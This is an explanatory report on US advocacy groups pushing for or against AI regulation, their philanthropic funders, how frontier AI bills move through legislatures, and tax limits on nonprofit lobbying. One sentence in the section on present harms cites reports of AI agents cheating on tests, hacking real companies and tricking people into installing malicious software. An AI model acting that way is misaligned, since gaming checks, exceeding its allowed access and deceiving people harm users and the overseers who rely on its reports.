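# Tech accountability advocacy and philanthropically funded nonprofits in US AI regulation

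## The groups, their aims and how US AI law is made

The Tech Oversight Project is an American nonprofit that campaigns for legal limits on the largest technology companies. It launched on 18 January 2022 with antitrust as its first cause. Common Dreams (2022) reported that day that the group wanted Congress to pass the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have outlawed certain anti-competitive conduct by major platforms, and planned to run its push for the bill like an election campaign. Its executive director, Sacha Haworth, came from Democratic politics and wanted the group to be "a direct counterweight" to NetChoice and the Connected Commerce Council, two organisations that oppose regulation and receive funding from large technology companies. According to Competition Policy International's *Tech Oversight Project Pushes For New Antitrust Legislation* (2022), most of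 the group's money came from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, and from the advocacy arm of the Economic Security Project, a nonprofit that the Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes helped to lead.

Congress never passed the antitrust bill. The Tech Oversight Project's undated web page *Who We Are* gives antitrust legislation as the group's purpose and does not mention AI, but by 2025 its staff were also working on AI. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) condemned a House Republican plan, published that May, to stop states from making or enforcing AI laws for ten years. The group also backed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a bill on the most capable AI models, throughout that year's legislative session. When the governor signed the bill in December, The Tech Oversight Project (2025) called it a victory over "Big Tech super PACs".

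Many of the organisations that press for or against AI laws in the United States depend on money from people who grew rich in technology, but these organisations have very different aims.

### Three kinds of organisation

The Tech Oversight Project is a tech accountability group, meaning a nonprofit that seeks legal limits on technology companies, usually on competition, privacy, child safety and the harms AI already causes. Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog founded in the 1970s, works on the same issues, as does Demand Progress, which organises petitions and joint letters to Congress.

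AI safety groups are nonprofits whose main concern is severe or catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems. They include the Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, and Public First Action, which is also active in elections. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the politics of AI, describes a network around Public First Action with one political committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. The people behind it believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic, that its developers need binding rules now, and that both parties have to take up the issue.

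The other side consists of groups that the industry funds or that oppose regulation. NetChoice is an older example. Leading the Future, the best known of the new groups, is a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it acts independently of candidates. Its large donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Gage's summary, it argues that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should displace state laws. Engine, which lobbies for startups, complains in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that rules for the largest models still affect the small companies that build on them.

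These labels describe what a group wants, which may not match who funds it. Public First Action's biggest known backer is Anthropic, which builds the kind of model that the group wants to regulate, so there is AI industry money on both sides. Not every industry group opposes every rule. The Chamber of Progress, a coalition whose funders include technology companies, asked the incoming Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Engine noted that OpenAI endorsed Illinois's bill on frontier models after opposing earlier ones in other states.

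Gage divides the field more finely, into six factions. One of them, the "AI populists", holds that the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. The Tech Oversight Project talks about AI in a similar way, whereas AI safety groups worry that a system might do great damage no matter who owns it.

### Present harms and catastrophic risk

The accountability groups came to AI from earlier disputes with the same companies over monopoly, personal data and what social media does to children. Those disputes involved people who had already been harmed and could testify. AI safety groups began with a forecast of what more capable systems might do. Much of their early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its members had come to rank AI among the gravest risks to humanity.

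In autumn 2023 the Omidyar Network commissioned focus groups to help it decide what to fund, and participants put immediate harms such as racial bias, deepfakes and threats to intellectual property ahead of existential risk, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The foundation then announced a round of AI grants with the same priorities. One of the first went to the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a trade union body, to bring workers' experiences of AI to Congress and statehouses. Another paid for auditing and testing of AI systems. Focus groups are weak evidence of public opinion because they are small and a moderator steers them, and this sponsor was already a critic of concentrated technology markets. They are better evidence of how a major funder of accountability groups justified its choice. Omidyar Network still organises its work under online safety, competition, public digital infrastructure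 and workers.

Part of the disagreement was about lawmakers' limited time. A legislature passes few technology bills in a year, and a hearing on engineered pandemics takes time that could go to hiring software. Those who put present harms first could point to documented cases and to agencies that already knew how to investigate them. AI safety advocates answered that some harms are too large to regulate after the fact, so the rules have to be in place before any such harm occurs.

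The two concerns also lead to different laws, because a rule against biased hiring mostly binds the employer who uses the software, while a rule against helping someone build a biological weapon has to bind the company that trained the model.

An attack on state law, where both had won or hoped to win something, brought the groups together. In November 2025 Republican leaders were considering adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and more than 250 organisations, including the Tech Oversight Project, wrote to Congress against it. The passage quoted in Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) covers rent-setting algorithms, civil rights violations, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the production of biological weapons. Two years earlier, these concerns would probably have been split between two letters. In April 2026 AI safety organisations joined child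 safety, disability rights and watchdog groups in asking Democratic members of Congress to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026).

Signing the same letter is easy, though, and these letters were all written to oppose something. Reactions to a federal draft in June 2026 showed how much the groups' reasons still differed. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed national rules for AI developers together with a three-year suspension of certain state laws. Public Citizen objected in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) that states would lose the power to protect people. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that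 the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". An amendment that satisfied one of these groups might have done nothing for the other.

Events have also narrowed the gap somewhat. In September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) cited recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. Such harms are hard to call speculative, and accountability groups can campaign on them without changing how they work.

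### What frontier AI means in law

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A legal definition must be more precise, so US bills usually set a threshold for the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. They often add a second test based on the cost of that computation or the developer's revenue. The idea of a computation threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which set it at 10^26 operations. These tests exclude nearly every company that merely uses AI.

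The range of harms covered is also narrow. The state bills compared in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and serious crimes that an AI system commits with minimal human control. Most also cover loss of control over the AI itself. Their thresholds for catastrophe start at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The federal bill that grew out of the Obernolte–Trahan draft similarly defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

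Such a definition excludes discrimination in hiring and a chatbot that harms one child, however serious the harm. These laws mostly require developers to assess their models' dangerous capabilities, take steps against the risks, and publish a safety framework explaining how they do so. Both the definition and the requirements fit the AI safety groups' agenda much better than the accountability groups'. The Tech Oversight Project's campaign for RAISE was therefore a real change of position, though the group relied largely on parents and the language of child protection.

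Preemption, the other term that runs through these fights, is the displacement of state law by federal law.

### The path of a bill, and where outsiders come in

In a state legislature, a member introduces a bill, one or more committees hear it and vote on it, and then the full chamber votes. The second chamber does the same, and both must approve identical text before the governor can sign it. Nebraska is the exception because it has only one chamber.

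Several bills that LexBlog tracked in the 2026 sessions show what can happen between those votes. Oklahoma's House amended a Senate bill, so it went back to the Senate to approve the changes. In Hawaii, a conference committee made up of a few members from each chamber agreed on a text, and both chambers then had to vote again. Michigan's Democratic-controlled Senate passed a bill 20 to 17 and sent it to the Republican-controlled House.

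Outside groups can act at each step, but the earliest is often the most valuable because those who help write a bill set the terms of the debate. In California, a group in this role is formally called a sponsor. It publicly backs the bill and often drafts it, while a legislator carries it. In committee, groups testify, file letters of support or opposition and propose amendments. Opponents can win major changes at this stage without defeating the bill. RAISE originally required developers to have outsiders evaluate their models, but after what CSIS called "fierce opposition", the signed text did not include this requirement. Illinois later passed a law requiring third-party audits from 2028.

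After a legislature passes a bill, advocates can still lobby the governor to sign it, veto it or seek changes. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an early and demanding frontier AI bill, in September 2024. New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, which left half a year to lobby her. More than 150 parents wrote to her in December asking her to sign, and The Tech Oversight Project (2025) publicised their letter while urging her not to water the bill down. She signed on condition of changes, which the legislature enacted the following spring, according to *AI Law Center* (2026), a tracker run by the law firm Orrick. Comparing a group's original proposal only with the bill passed in June would miss these changes.

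A federal bill follows the same outline but can fail at more stages. Members may first circulate a discussion draft to find out who will object, as with the Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026. On 23 July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the same package, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Most bills never get out of committee, but the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, on age checks for chatbots. A bill then needs a majority in the House and, usually, 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate. The president then signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Bills that have not passed when a two-year Congress ends must be reintroduced, so the FRONTIER Act lapses in early January 2027 unless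 the outgoing Congress passes it first.

Congressional leaders can bypass the usual process by attaching a proposal to a bill that has to pass anyway. Supporters of overriding state AI laws tried this twice in 2025, first with the budget package and then with the defence bill. The budget route also avoids the 60-vote hurdle. There may be no hearing on the proposal, and outside groups may have only days to respond, so they need a coalition that can produce hundreds of signatures and many phone calls at once.

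The remaining way to influence AI law is through elections, where super PACs can reward or punish lawmakers for their votes. In April 2026, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) reviewed the Federal Election Commission filings of the super PAC Leading the Future and publicised its donors and its transfers to affiliated committees, hoping to make the group's support a liability for candidates.

### The position in December 2026

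California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examines these laws. Illinois did so most recently, when Governor JB Pritzker signed its bill on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Connecticut's legislature has also passed a broader AI bill with provisions on frontier models, and Governor Ned Lamont said he would sign it. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. Federal proposals include the FRONTIER Act and a Senate draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in its client note *The 2026 Midterms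 and AI* (2026), counted 256 Democratic seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, and it expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act within the first few months of the new year. With 55 senators, Democrats would still need five Republican votes to end debate on such a bill, and President Trump's signature to enact it without having to override a veto.

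## Finding out who pays for a group

No public register lists the donors of every American advocacy group, so finding out who pays for one means combining several sources. A sensible order is to start with the group's website, then check the grant lists of likely funders, tax returns, lobbying registers and finally the press.

### What each record contains

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, is unusually open about its donors. Its *Our Funding* lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its month and amount. Advocacy groups more often name donors without giving amounts. They also tend to introduce the names with "like" or "such as", so there may be other donors, and they seldom date the list. These lists are most useful as a source of names to look up elsewhere.

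Many foundations publish a database of their grants. The Ford Foundation's, for example, lists $625,000 for the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group. Ford approved $375,000 in August 2025 and added $250,000 in January 2026, for an unnamed initiative on labour, technology and antitrust.

The grantee in a database may also be only an intermediary. Projects without their own tax exemption often use a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives money on their behalf. Ford Foundation's *New Venture Fund* records a $200,000 grant to a large sponsor of this kind, but the money was for the Accountable Tech Education Fund, to build public pressure for AI rules, which someone who looked only at the grantee's name would miss. Grant lists also change, so it is worth saving a copy. An earlier version of Omidyar Network's list of current grants had $350,000 for Accountable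 Tech, through a sponsor called North Fund, and $550,000 for the children's charity 5Rights. Neither is in a later version, presumably because the network moves finished grants to an archive.

Most tax-exempt organisations file an annual tax return called Form 990, which anyone may read. An organisation with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets can file a shorter form, and one with revenue below $50,000 need only send an electronic postcard, according to *Data Transfer Project Inc*, an entry in ProPublica's database of returns. The full form shows income, spending and executive pay, and a schedule lists the larger grants the organisation made to others. The public copy normally omits donors' names, both for charities and for 501(c)(4) organisations, the tax-exempt groups that may lobby without limit. Private foundations file a different version, Form 990-PF, which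 lists every grant they paid, so it is usually easier to trace money from the giver than from the recipient.

The American Economic Liberties Project shows how a group's financial records can be combined with a funder's. ProPublica's *American Economic Liberties Project* lists the group's 2024 revenue as $4.5 million, 98% of it contributions from unnamed donors. Omidyar Network Fund's *Form 990-PF* for the same year includes $350,000 to the group for general operating support, and Omidyar Network's own list dates a grant of that size to June 2024. That one foundation supplied about 8% of the group's revenue.

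Donor-advised funds make it hard to trace a grant to its original donor. A donor pays into an account at a charity and recommends grants from it, and the charity's public return names the recipients but not the donor behind each grant. A limited-liability company (LLC) discloses even less, because it is an ordinary business and files no public return. Several donors with technology fortunes give partly through LLCs. Public returns also arrive late. With an extension, an organisation can file its return for a calendar year in November of the next, so much of the funding for the 2026 fights over AI regulation will not be public until late 2027.

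Lobbying registers are quicker. Alpine Group Partners (2025) registered to lobby Congress for Omidyar Network's service company from 1 September 2025, and the filing was public by late October. It names four lobbyists and lists their past jobs in Congress, which were with members of both parties. It describes what they would lobby on only as "Technology issues". Quarterly reports later add fees and more detail on the issues, but this kind of register shows who hired a lobbyist, not who funds the client.

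Reporters can sometimes get figures that don't appear in any filing. In October 2025, Pluribus News' *Omidyar Network funding pro-regulation groups to counter Big Tech lobbying* reported that the network had spent more than $10 million in California over about 18 months. Tax returns for most of that period did not yet exist, so outsiders could not have used them to work out the figure. Press reports also contain most of the mistakes about funding, usually because a writer has treated a looser connection as a donation.

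### The funders behind calls for regulation

Pierre Omidyar's fortune reaches nonprofits through at least three channels. His foundation paid out $38.1 million in grants for all causes in 2024. His LLC funds groups that the foundation would find harder to support, including 501(c)(4)s. Beth Kanter, then head of advocacy at Omidyar Network, explained that the law did not require the LLC to disclose these payments. She voluntarily published the names of its 2019 recipients, including Public Citizen, but not the amounts. The Omidyars also give personally. *2024 Omidyar Family 501(c)(4) Disclosures* (Omidyar, 2025) lists $16.4 million for that year, most of it to the advocacy arm of Democracy Fund. None of the four recipients is a tech accountability group. One of them, the Public First Law Center, has no connection to the AI safety group Public First Action, though someone searching for "Public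 First" could easily confuse the two.

The $10 million for California also needs careful interpretation because it includes investments in private companies and research grants. Pluribus News named five recipients that were active in the state capital, including Common Sense Media, TechEquity and the Tech Oversight Project's California branch. Anamitra Deb, a senior vice president of the network, called its money "tiny drops in the bucket" compared with what the industry can spend.

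The Economic Security Project both campaigns and disburses grants. Its *Form 990* for 2022 describes it as a "convener, strategist and funder". Much of its money for antitrust work comes from other foundations. Ford Foundation's *Economic Security Project, Inc* records $975,000 in 2022 for the project's Anti-Monopoly Fund, and Omidyar Network approved $750,000 in 2022 and $400,000 in 2023 for the project's advocacy arm, Economic Security Project Action.

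In October 2025, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, promised a much larger sum of $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year. Its members include Omidyar Network, Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025), each must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, the protection of artists, work and personal security. A member could meet its obligation by funding school programmes unrelated to legislation. The members planned to coordinate their own grants first and to pool money in 2026, so adding the $500 million to each foundation's separate AI giving would count some grants twice. Ground News' *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder's philanthropy* (2026) reported that Omidyar Network's incoming chief executive, Michele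 Jawando, would also co-chair the coalition.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. It mainly distributes the money of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. An outside estimate based on its published grants puts its AI safety giving at $400 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026. Only part of this pays for policy work, but policy has become more important to the organisation. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced in July that Watney would build a separate team for grants on US AI policy.

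The Survival and Flourishing Fund is smaller and easier to study. It distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Evaluators judge the applications, and Tallinn makes the final decision on the amounts. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) itemises nearly all of a $34.33 million round. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI and funds other campaigners. Its money comes largely from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. New donors with shares in Anthropic and OpenAI could soon outspend all of these funders except Coefficient Giving.

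### Money for light regulation and federal override

Industry money is easiest to see in super PACs, which must name their donors. Trade associations file Form 990 like other tax-exempt groups, but the public return does not break down dues by member. Chamber of Progress names its corporate partners and NetChoice names its members, but neither list gives amounts. A reader can learn that Meta belongs to NetChoice, but not what share of the budget it pays.

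NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Alphabet, Meta and X, supported the 2025 proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws. Its tax return shows which nonprofits it funds. Issue One, a nonprofit that works on money in politics, used the return to trace NetChoice's funding of Patriot Voices, a conservative group founded by the former senator Rick Santorum. NetChoice gave $580,000 of the roughly $740,000 that Patriot Voices raised in 2024, or 78%, although the group's name suggests a membership of concerned citizens. NetChoice gave no other nonprofit more that year.

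Outsiders cannot tell whose dues paid for the grant. Patriot Voices also works on other causes, so the whole $580,000 should not be counted as spending on federal override. The same caution applies to general grants on the other side. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, complained to Pluribus News that Omidyar Network pays for several nonprofits that together form an "echo chamber". He has a point, because a letter from five groups with the same main donor is weaker evidence of broad support than the number of signatures suggests. NetChoice's grant to Patriot Voices raises the same problem.

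Market-oriented think tanks are usually charities, so here too the search has to begin with the funders. A think tank's general attitude to markets is a poor guide to who pays for it. Foundations linked to the industrialist Charles Koch have long supported the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, whose scholars argue for light regulation of technology. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, was expected to receive $777,000 from Tallinn in 2025, more than Encode or the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. Coefficient Giving was an early funder of the Institute for Progress, which wants faster scientific and industrial development.

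### Tracing the Tech Oversight Project

The Tech Oversight Project says all its funding comes from philanthropic organisations "like Omidyar Network and Economic Security Project Action". It also says it has worked on one-off public projects with DuckDuckGo and Proton, two smaller companies that compete with Google. The statement includes no amounts, and other foundations may also fund the group.

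Omidyar Network's grant list has two entries for the group: $150,000, approved in December 2023, and $350,000, approved in March 2024. How much these grants matter depends on the group's total income. Lucidodata, a site that republishes tax data, classes the group as a 501(c)(4) in its entry *The Tech Oversight Project* and puts its revenue at about $782,000 in 2023 and $910,000 in 2024. If the group booked each grant in the year of approval, Omidyar Network supplied 19% of its income in 2023 and 38% in 2024. The true shares could be higher, since the list stops in July 2024 and omits finished grants. Lucidodata also shows expenses of $0 for both years, which cannot be right for an organisation with paid staff, so the original return is a better source for exact figures.

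The Omidyar Network Fund's tax return lists no 2024 grant to the Tech Oversight Project, and the foundation answered "No" to the question of whether it had transferred cash to any exempt organisation that is not a charity. Omidyar Network approved the grant but probably paid it through its LLC, which does not have to report it. A search that began with the tax return would therefore have missed the grant, which appears only on the voluntary list.

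Economic Security Project Action creates a different difficulty, because Omidyar Network funds it too. If it passed on $100,000 of Omidyar money to the Tech Oversight Project, adding up every grant in the chain would count that money twice, once for each grant, and exaggerate how much money the movement has. Looking only at direct grants would understate how far the Tech Oversight Project depends on Omidyar. Researchers can avoid both errors by counting money where it is finally spent when they measure the movement's size, and tracing it back to the first donor when they measure a group's dependence.

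The public record contains little about who has funded Sacha Haworth's organisation since mid-2024. Omidyar Network was still a supporter in October 2025, when Haworth told Pluribus News that partners like it gave her organisation "a fighting chance".

### Tracing Encode

Encode began in 2020 as Encode Justice, a student campaign against biased algorithms, and later formally sponsored SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, told Politico in 2023 that Omidyar's philanthropies provided most of the group's money, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). An earlier profile in The Hindu named Omidyar Network first among its backers, followed by the We Are Family Foundation, America's Promise Alliance, a Princeton prize and individual donors.

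The list that Encode published in 2026 still includes We Are Family and America's Promise, but not Omidyar Network. The additions include the Heising-Simons Foundation, Prince Harry and Meghan's Archewell Foundation, and two of the best-known funders of AI safety, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at top AI companies.

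Omidyar's money may still reach Encode, even though Encode no longer lists him as a funder. The first funder on Encode's list is the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, a pool to which several philanthropies contribute. Pluribus News reported that Omidyar Network supports youth groups through this fund, which awarded $2.4 million to 18 organisations in 2025. One of the fund's founders, Emma Leiken, worked at Omidyar Network, according to *Tech and Society*, a page from another foundation. The same page lists Archewell as a member of the fund's advisory committee, and Encode lists Archewell separately as a funder. If Omidyar Network and Archewell both pay into the pool, anyone who adds their contributions to the pool's grant to Encode will count the same dollars twice. The Washington Examiner wrote that recent tax filings show grantmakers linked to Omidyar still giving to Encode, but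 gave no sums.

The clearest figure comes from Tallinn's fund, which recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025. The $234,000 shown in brackets beside it is a "speculation grant", an advance awarded before the evaluators finish. The fund deducts this advance from the final amount, so the total is $516,000, not $750,000. On this evidence, "Omidyar-funded" was a fair short description of Encode in 2023 but is now incomplete, because AI safety donors pay for a substantial part of its work.

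### Tracing Secure AI Project

Secure AI Project, which lobbies for state laws on frontier AI, does not disclose its donors, so the Washington Examiner looked at its staff. Nick Beckstead, who heads the group, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, and the group's policy director also worked there. The article noted that Moskovitz, whose money Open Philanthropy distributed, is a major Democratic donor, and it described Secure AI Project as having financial ties to the left.

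A staff member's past job does not show who funds a group. Treating former employers as donors would also tie Coefficient Giving to the free-market right, because Caleb Watney once worked at the R Street Institute and held a fellowship at Mercatus. A person's career can show whom they know and which ideas they have absorbed, and it may be a reason to search a particular funder's grant list, but only a grant would show that Moskovitz pays for the group.

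The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list includes a grant from Tallinn to Secure AI Project. The totals column shows a final recommendation of $383,000, next to an advance, called a speculation grant, of $520,000. Under the fund's rules the larger sum replaces the smaller one, so the correct figure is $520,000. Copying the total would understate the grant by $137,000, and adding the two numbers would overstate it by $383,000.

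The group's other donors and total budget are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Tallinn pays for most of it or a small part. Lobbying records show some of its spending. In January 2026, Secure AI Project and Encode hired the same Nebraska law firm within days of each other, and by mid-March they had together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in the state. This is good evidence that the two groups work together. Tallinn funds both, which appears in his fund's grant list but not in the lobbying register.

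### How much of a funder's AI money reaches policy work

Much of a donor's AI budget pays for laboratory research, but reports on AI safety funding often quote the whole budget as if it paid for lobbying. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, for instance, announced money for technical work on making advanced systems safe, and FAR.AI was also due to receive $919,000 from Tallinn in 2025. Epoch AI received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 for general support of its research. This was not an advocacy grant, though lawmakers may well use Epoch's data.

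The Survival and Flourishing Fund itemises its grants, so readers can estimate the policy share. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the AI portion of that year's round at about $29 million. The estimate depends on which organisations count as doing policy work, so each row of the table uses a broader definition than the last and includes the rows above it.

| What counts as policy work | Running total | Share of AI money |
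|---|---:|---:|
| Four campaigning groups: AI Policy Institute, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Secure AI Project, Encode | $3.4 million | 12% |
| Also the Foundation for American Innovation | $4.2 million | 15% |
| Also twelve organisations for policy research and education, such as RAND's technology and security centre and the Centre for the Governance of AI | $10.6 million | 37% |
| Also three that combine research with public persuasion: AI Futures Project, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Palisade Research | $15.4 million | 53% |

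The first two rows are the most relevant to the question of who pays to change American law. Several of the twelve research organisations work mainly in Britain, continental Europe or at the United Nations, and some of their money was conditional. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, could collect $696,000 of its $756,000 only if it raised money from other donors. The five groups in the first two rows faced no such condition.

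The 12% to 15% figure is approximate. Tallinn's grants to these groups were for general support, so the groups could spend some of the money on research or office rent, while a research institute could use part of its own grant to brief legislators. The proportion also does not apply to Coefficient Giving, whose one grant to Epoch AI was more than five times what Tallinn's fund allotted to these five groups combined.

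## What the money can lawfully be spent on

Foundations usually give general grants to groups that lobby, which the groups may spend on anything within their purpose. Tax law encourages this kind of grant. A donor who wants to change the law can work through a private foundation, a charity, a 501(c)(4) organisation or a super PAC, each of which has more political freedom than the one before. In exchange for that freedom, the donor loses a tax deduction or, with a super PAC, is publicly named. Large donors therefore tend to use several at once.

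### Private foundations

A private foundation usually gets its money from one person, family or company and spends most of it on grants. The donor can deduct gifts to the foundation from taxable income and still decide where the money goes, even decades later. In return, the foundation must publicly disclose its grants and donors, and the law tightly restricts its political activity.

A private foundation owes a federal tax on forbidden payments. The IRS page *Private foundation taxable expenditures* lists these, including payments meant to influence legislation or the outcome of a particular election. The tax is 20% of the payment at first and 100% if the foundation fails to correct the mistake in time. A foundation may still publish non-partisan research on a bill or answer a legislative committee's written request for advice.

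Foundations nonetheless lawfully fund a good deal of lobbying, because the tax depends on what the foundation and the charity agreed, not on what the charity later does. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* gives the example of a charity that tells a foundation it does some lobbying on state mental health laws. The foundation makes a general support grant, the charity spends it on that lobbying, and the foundation owes no tax. If the two had agreed that the money was for the lobbying, it would have been "earmarked" and taxable. The IRS also counts unwritten agreements, so a promise made by telephone could make a grant taxable.

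The charity has its own lobbying limit, and Congress relied on that limit to control total lobbying. A foundation does not have to forbid lobbying in the grant agreement. Bolder Advocacy's *Private and Public Foundations May Fund Charities that Lobby* (2018), a guide for nonprofits and their funders, calls such a clause "unnecessarily restrictive".

A foundation that wants more say over the work can fund a specific project, even one that includes lobbying. Under the IRS's *Specific project grants*, the foundation's grants to the project in a given year may not exceed the non-lobbying part of the project's budget. If a charity plans a $500,000 project on AI and hiring, with $100,000 of it for lobbying, one foundation could give up to $400,000. The limit applies to each foundation separately, so two foundations could give $250,000 each and cover the whole budget, including the lobbying, without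 either owing tax.

Grants to a 501(c)(4) are much less attractive to foundations. The foundation has to supervise how the recipient spends the money, and the grant agreement must expressly ban lobbying with it, according to *Lobbying overview for private foundations*, a guide by the law firm Adler & Colvin. These restrictions would explain why Omidyar Network seems to have paid the Tech Oversight Project through its limited-liability company, which gets no charitable tax break but can pay for lobbying directly.

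Some foundations, such as community foundations, are legally public charities because they raise money from many donors. They may earmark a grant for lobbying, but Alliance for Justice's *How Can Foundations Support Policy Change* (2021) explains that the money then counts against both the grantmaker's lobbying limit and the recipient's.

### Charities and the 501(h) limit

A public charity may lobby within limits but may not support or oppose a candidate. Donors choose this form because their gifts are deductible, foundations can give to it easily, and its public tax return leaves out donors' names. A funder who mainly wants research, public education and a moderate amount of lobbying seldom has a reason to use any other.

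By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, and the law sets no numerical threshold for "substantial". A charity that lobbies too much can lose its tax exemption. It then owes a 5% tax on that year's lobbying spending, and managers who knowingly approved the spending may owe another 5%, according to the IRS. Because the limit is vague, cautious charities often lobby less than they legally could.

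Congress offers most of them a clearer alternative, known as the 501(h) election after the section of the tax code. "Election" here means a choice, which a charity makes by filing the one-page Form 5768. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out the resulting limit, which depends on how much the charity spends on its exempt purposes. That base is slightly smaller than its total budget, because some fundraising and investment costs don't count. For a charity that spends $3 million a year on its purposes, the sum is:

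| Part of the year's spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $1,500,000 | 5% | $75,000 |
| All $3,000,000 | | $300,000 |

The charity may spend the full $300,000 on direct lobbying, which means putting its view on a bill to legislators or their staff. At most a quarter of the $300,000, or $75,000, may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about a bill. Political Law Briefing (2026), a law firm's publication, gives the tax on spending above the limit as 25%, so a charity that spent $340,000 would owe $10,000 on the extra $40,000. It would risk its exemption only if its lobbying spending averaged more than one and a half times the limit over four years.

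The limit lets small charities spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying than large ones. A charity that spends $500,000 a year may use a fifth of it for lobbying, while one that spends $3 million may use a tenth. The limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million, so a charity with a $100 million budget may use only 1% of it.

$300,000 would pay for six campaigns on the scale of Secure AI Project and Encode's lobbying in Nebraska. The limit applies only to spending, so when volunteers telephone their senators, only the staff time spent organising them counts towards it. Much of a policy group's work is not lobbying in the legal sense. Studies that discuss a bill fairly and in full don't count, nor do comments on an agency's proposed regulation or testimony that a committee has requested in writing. A television campaign telling viewers to ring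 their senator does count, and $75,000 would pay for very little of it.

The IRS treats an appeal to voters on a ballot measure as direct lobbying, because the voters make the law. A charity campaigning on one of the 41 local measures on data centres in November 2026 could therefore have used its full lobbying allowance, not just the quarter available for grassroots work.

### How a sister 501(c)(4) removes the limit

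A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit if the lobbying serves its social welfare purpose. It may also support candidates, as long as that is not its main activity. *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022), prepared by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, contrasts this with the ban on campaigning by charities. The IRS has never said what percentage would make electoral work the main activity, but many lawyers advise clients to keep it below half of spending.

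Gifts to a 501(c)(4) are not deductible as charitable contributions, and most private foundations avoid them, but the organisation's public return omits donors' names. A 501(c)(4) therefore suits a wealthy individual who wants a particular bill passed and does not want to be named publicly.

Many advocacy groups set up both a 501(c)(3) charity and a 501(c)(4). The Center for AI Safety has an Action Fund, and the Economic Security Project has Economic Security Project Action. If the charity in the example had a sister 501(c)(4) that spent $1 million a year, the charity could still spend $300,000 on lobbying, and the sister could spend its whole $1 million that way, even if all of it went to appeals to the public. Together they could spend $1.3 million on lobbying, while a single charity with their combined budget of $4 million could spend $350,000.

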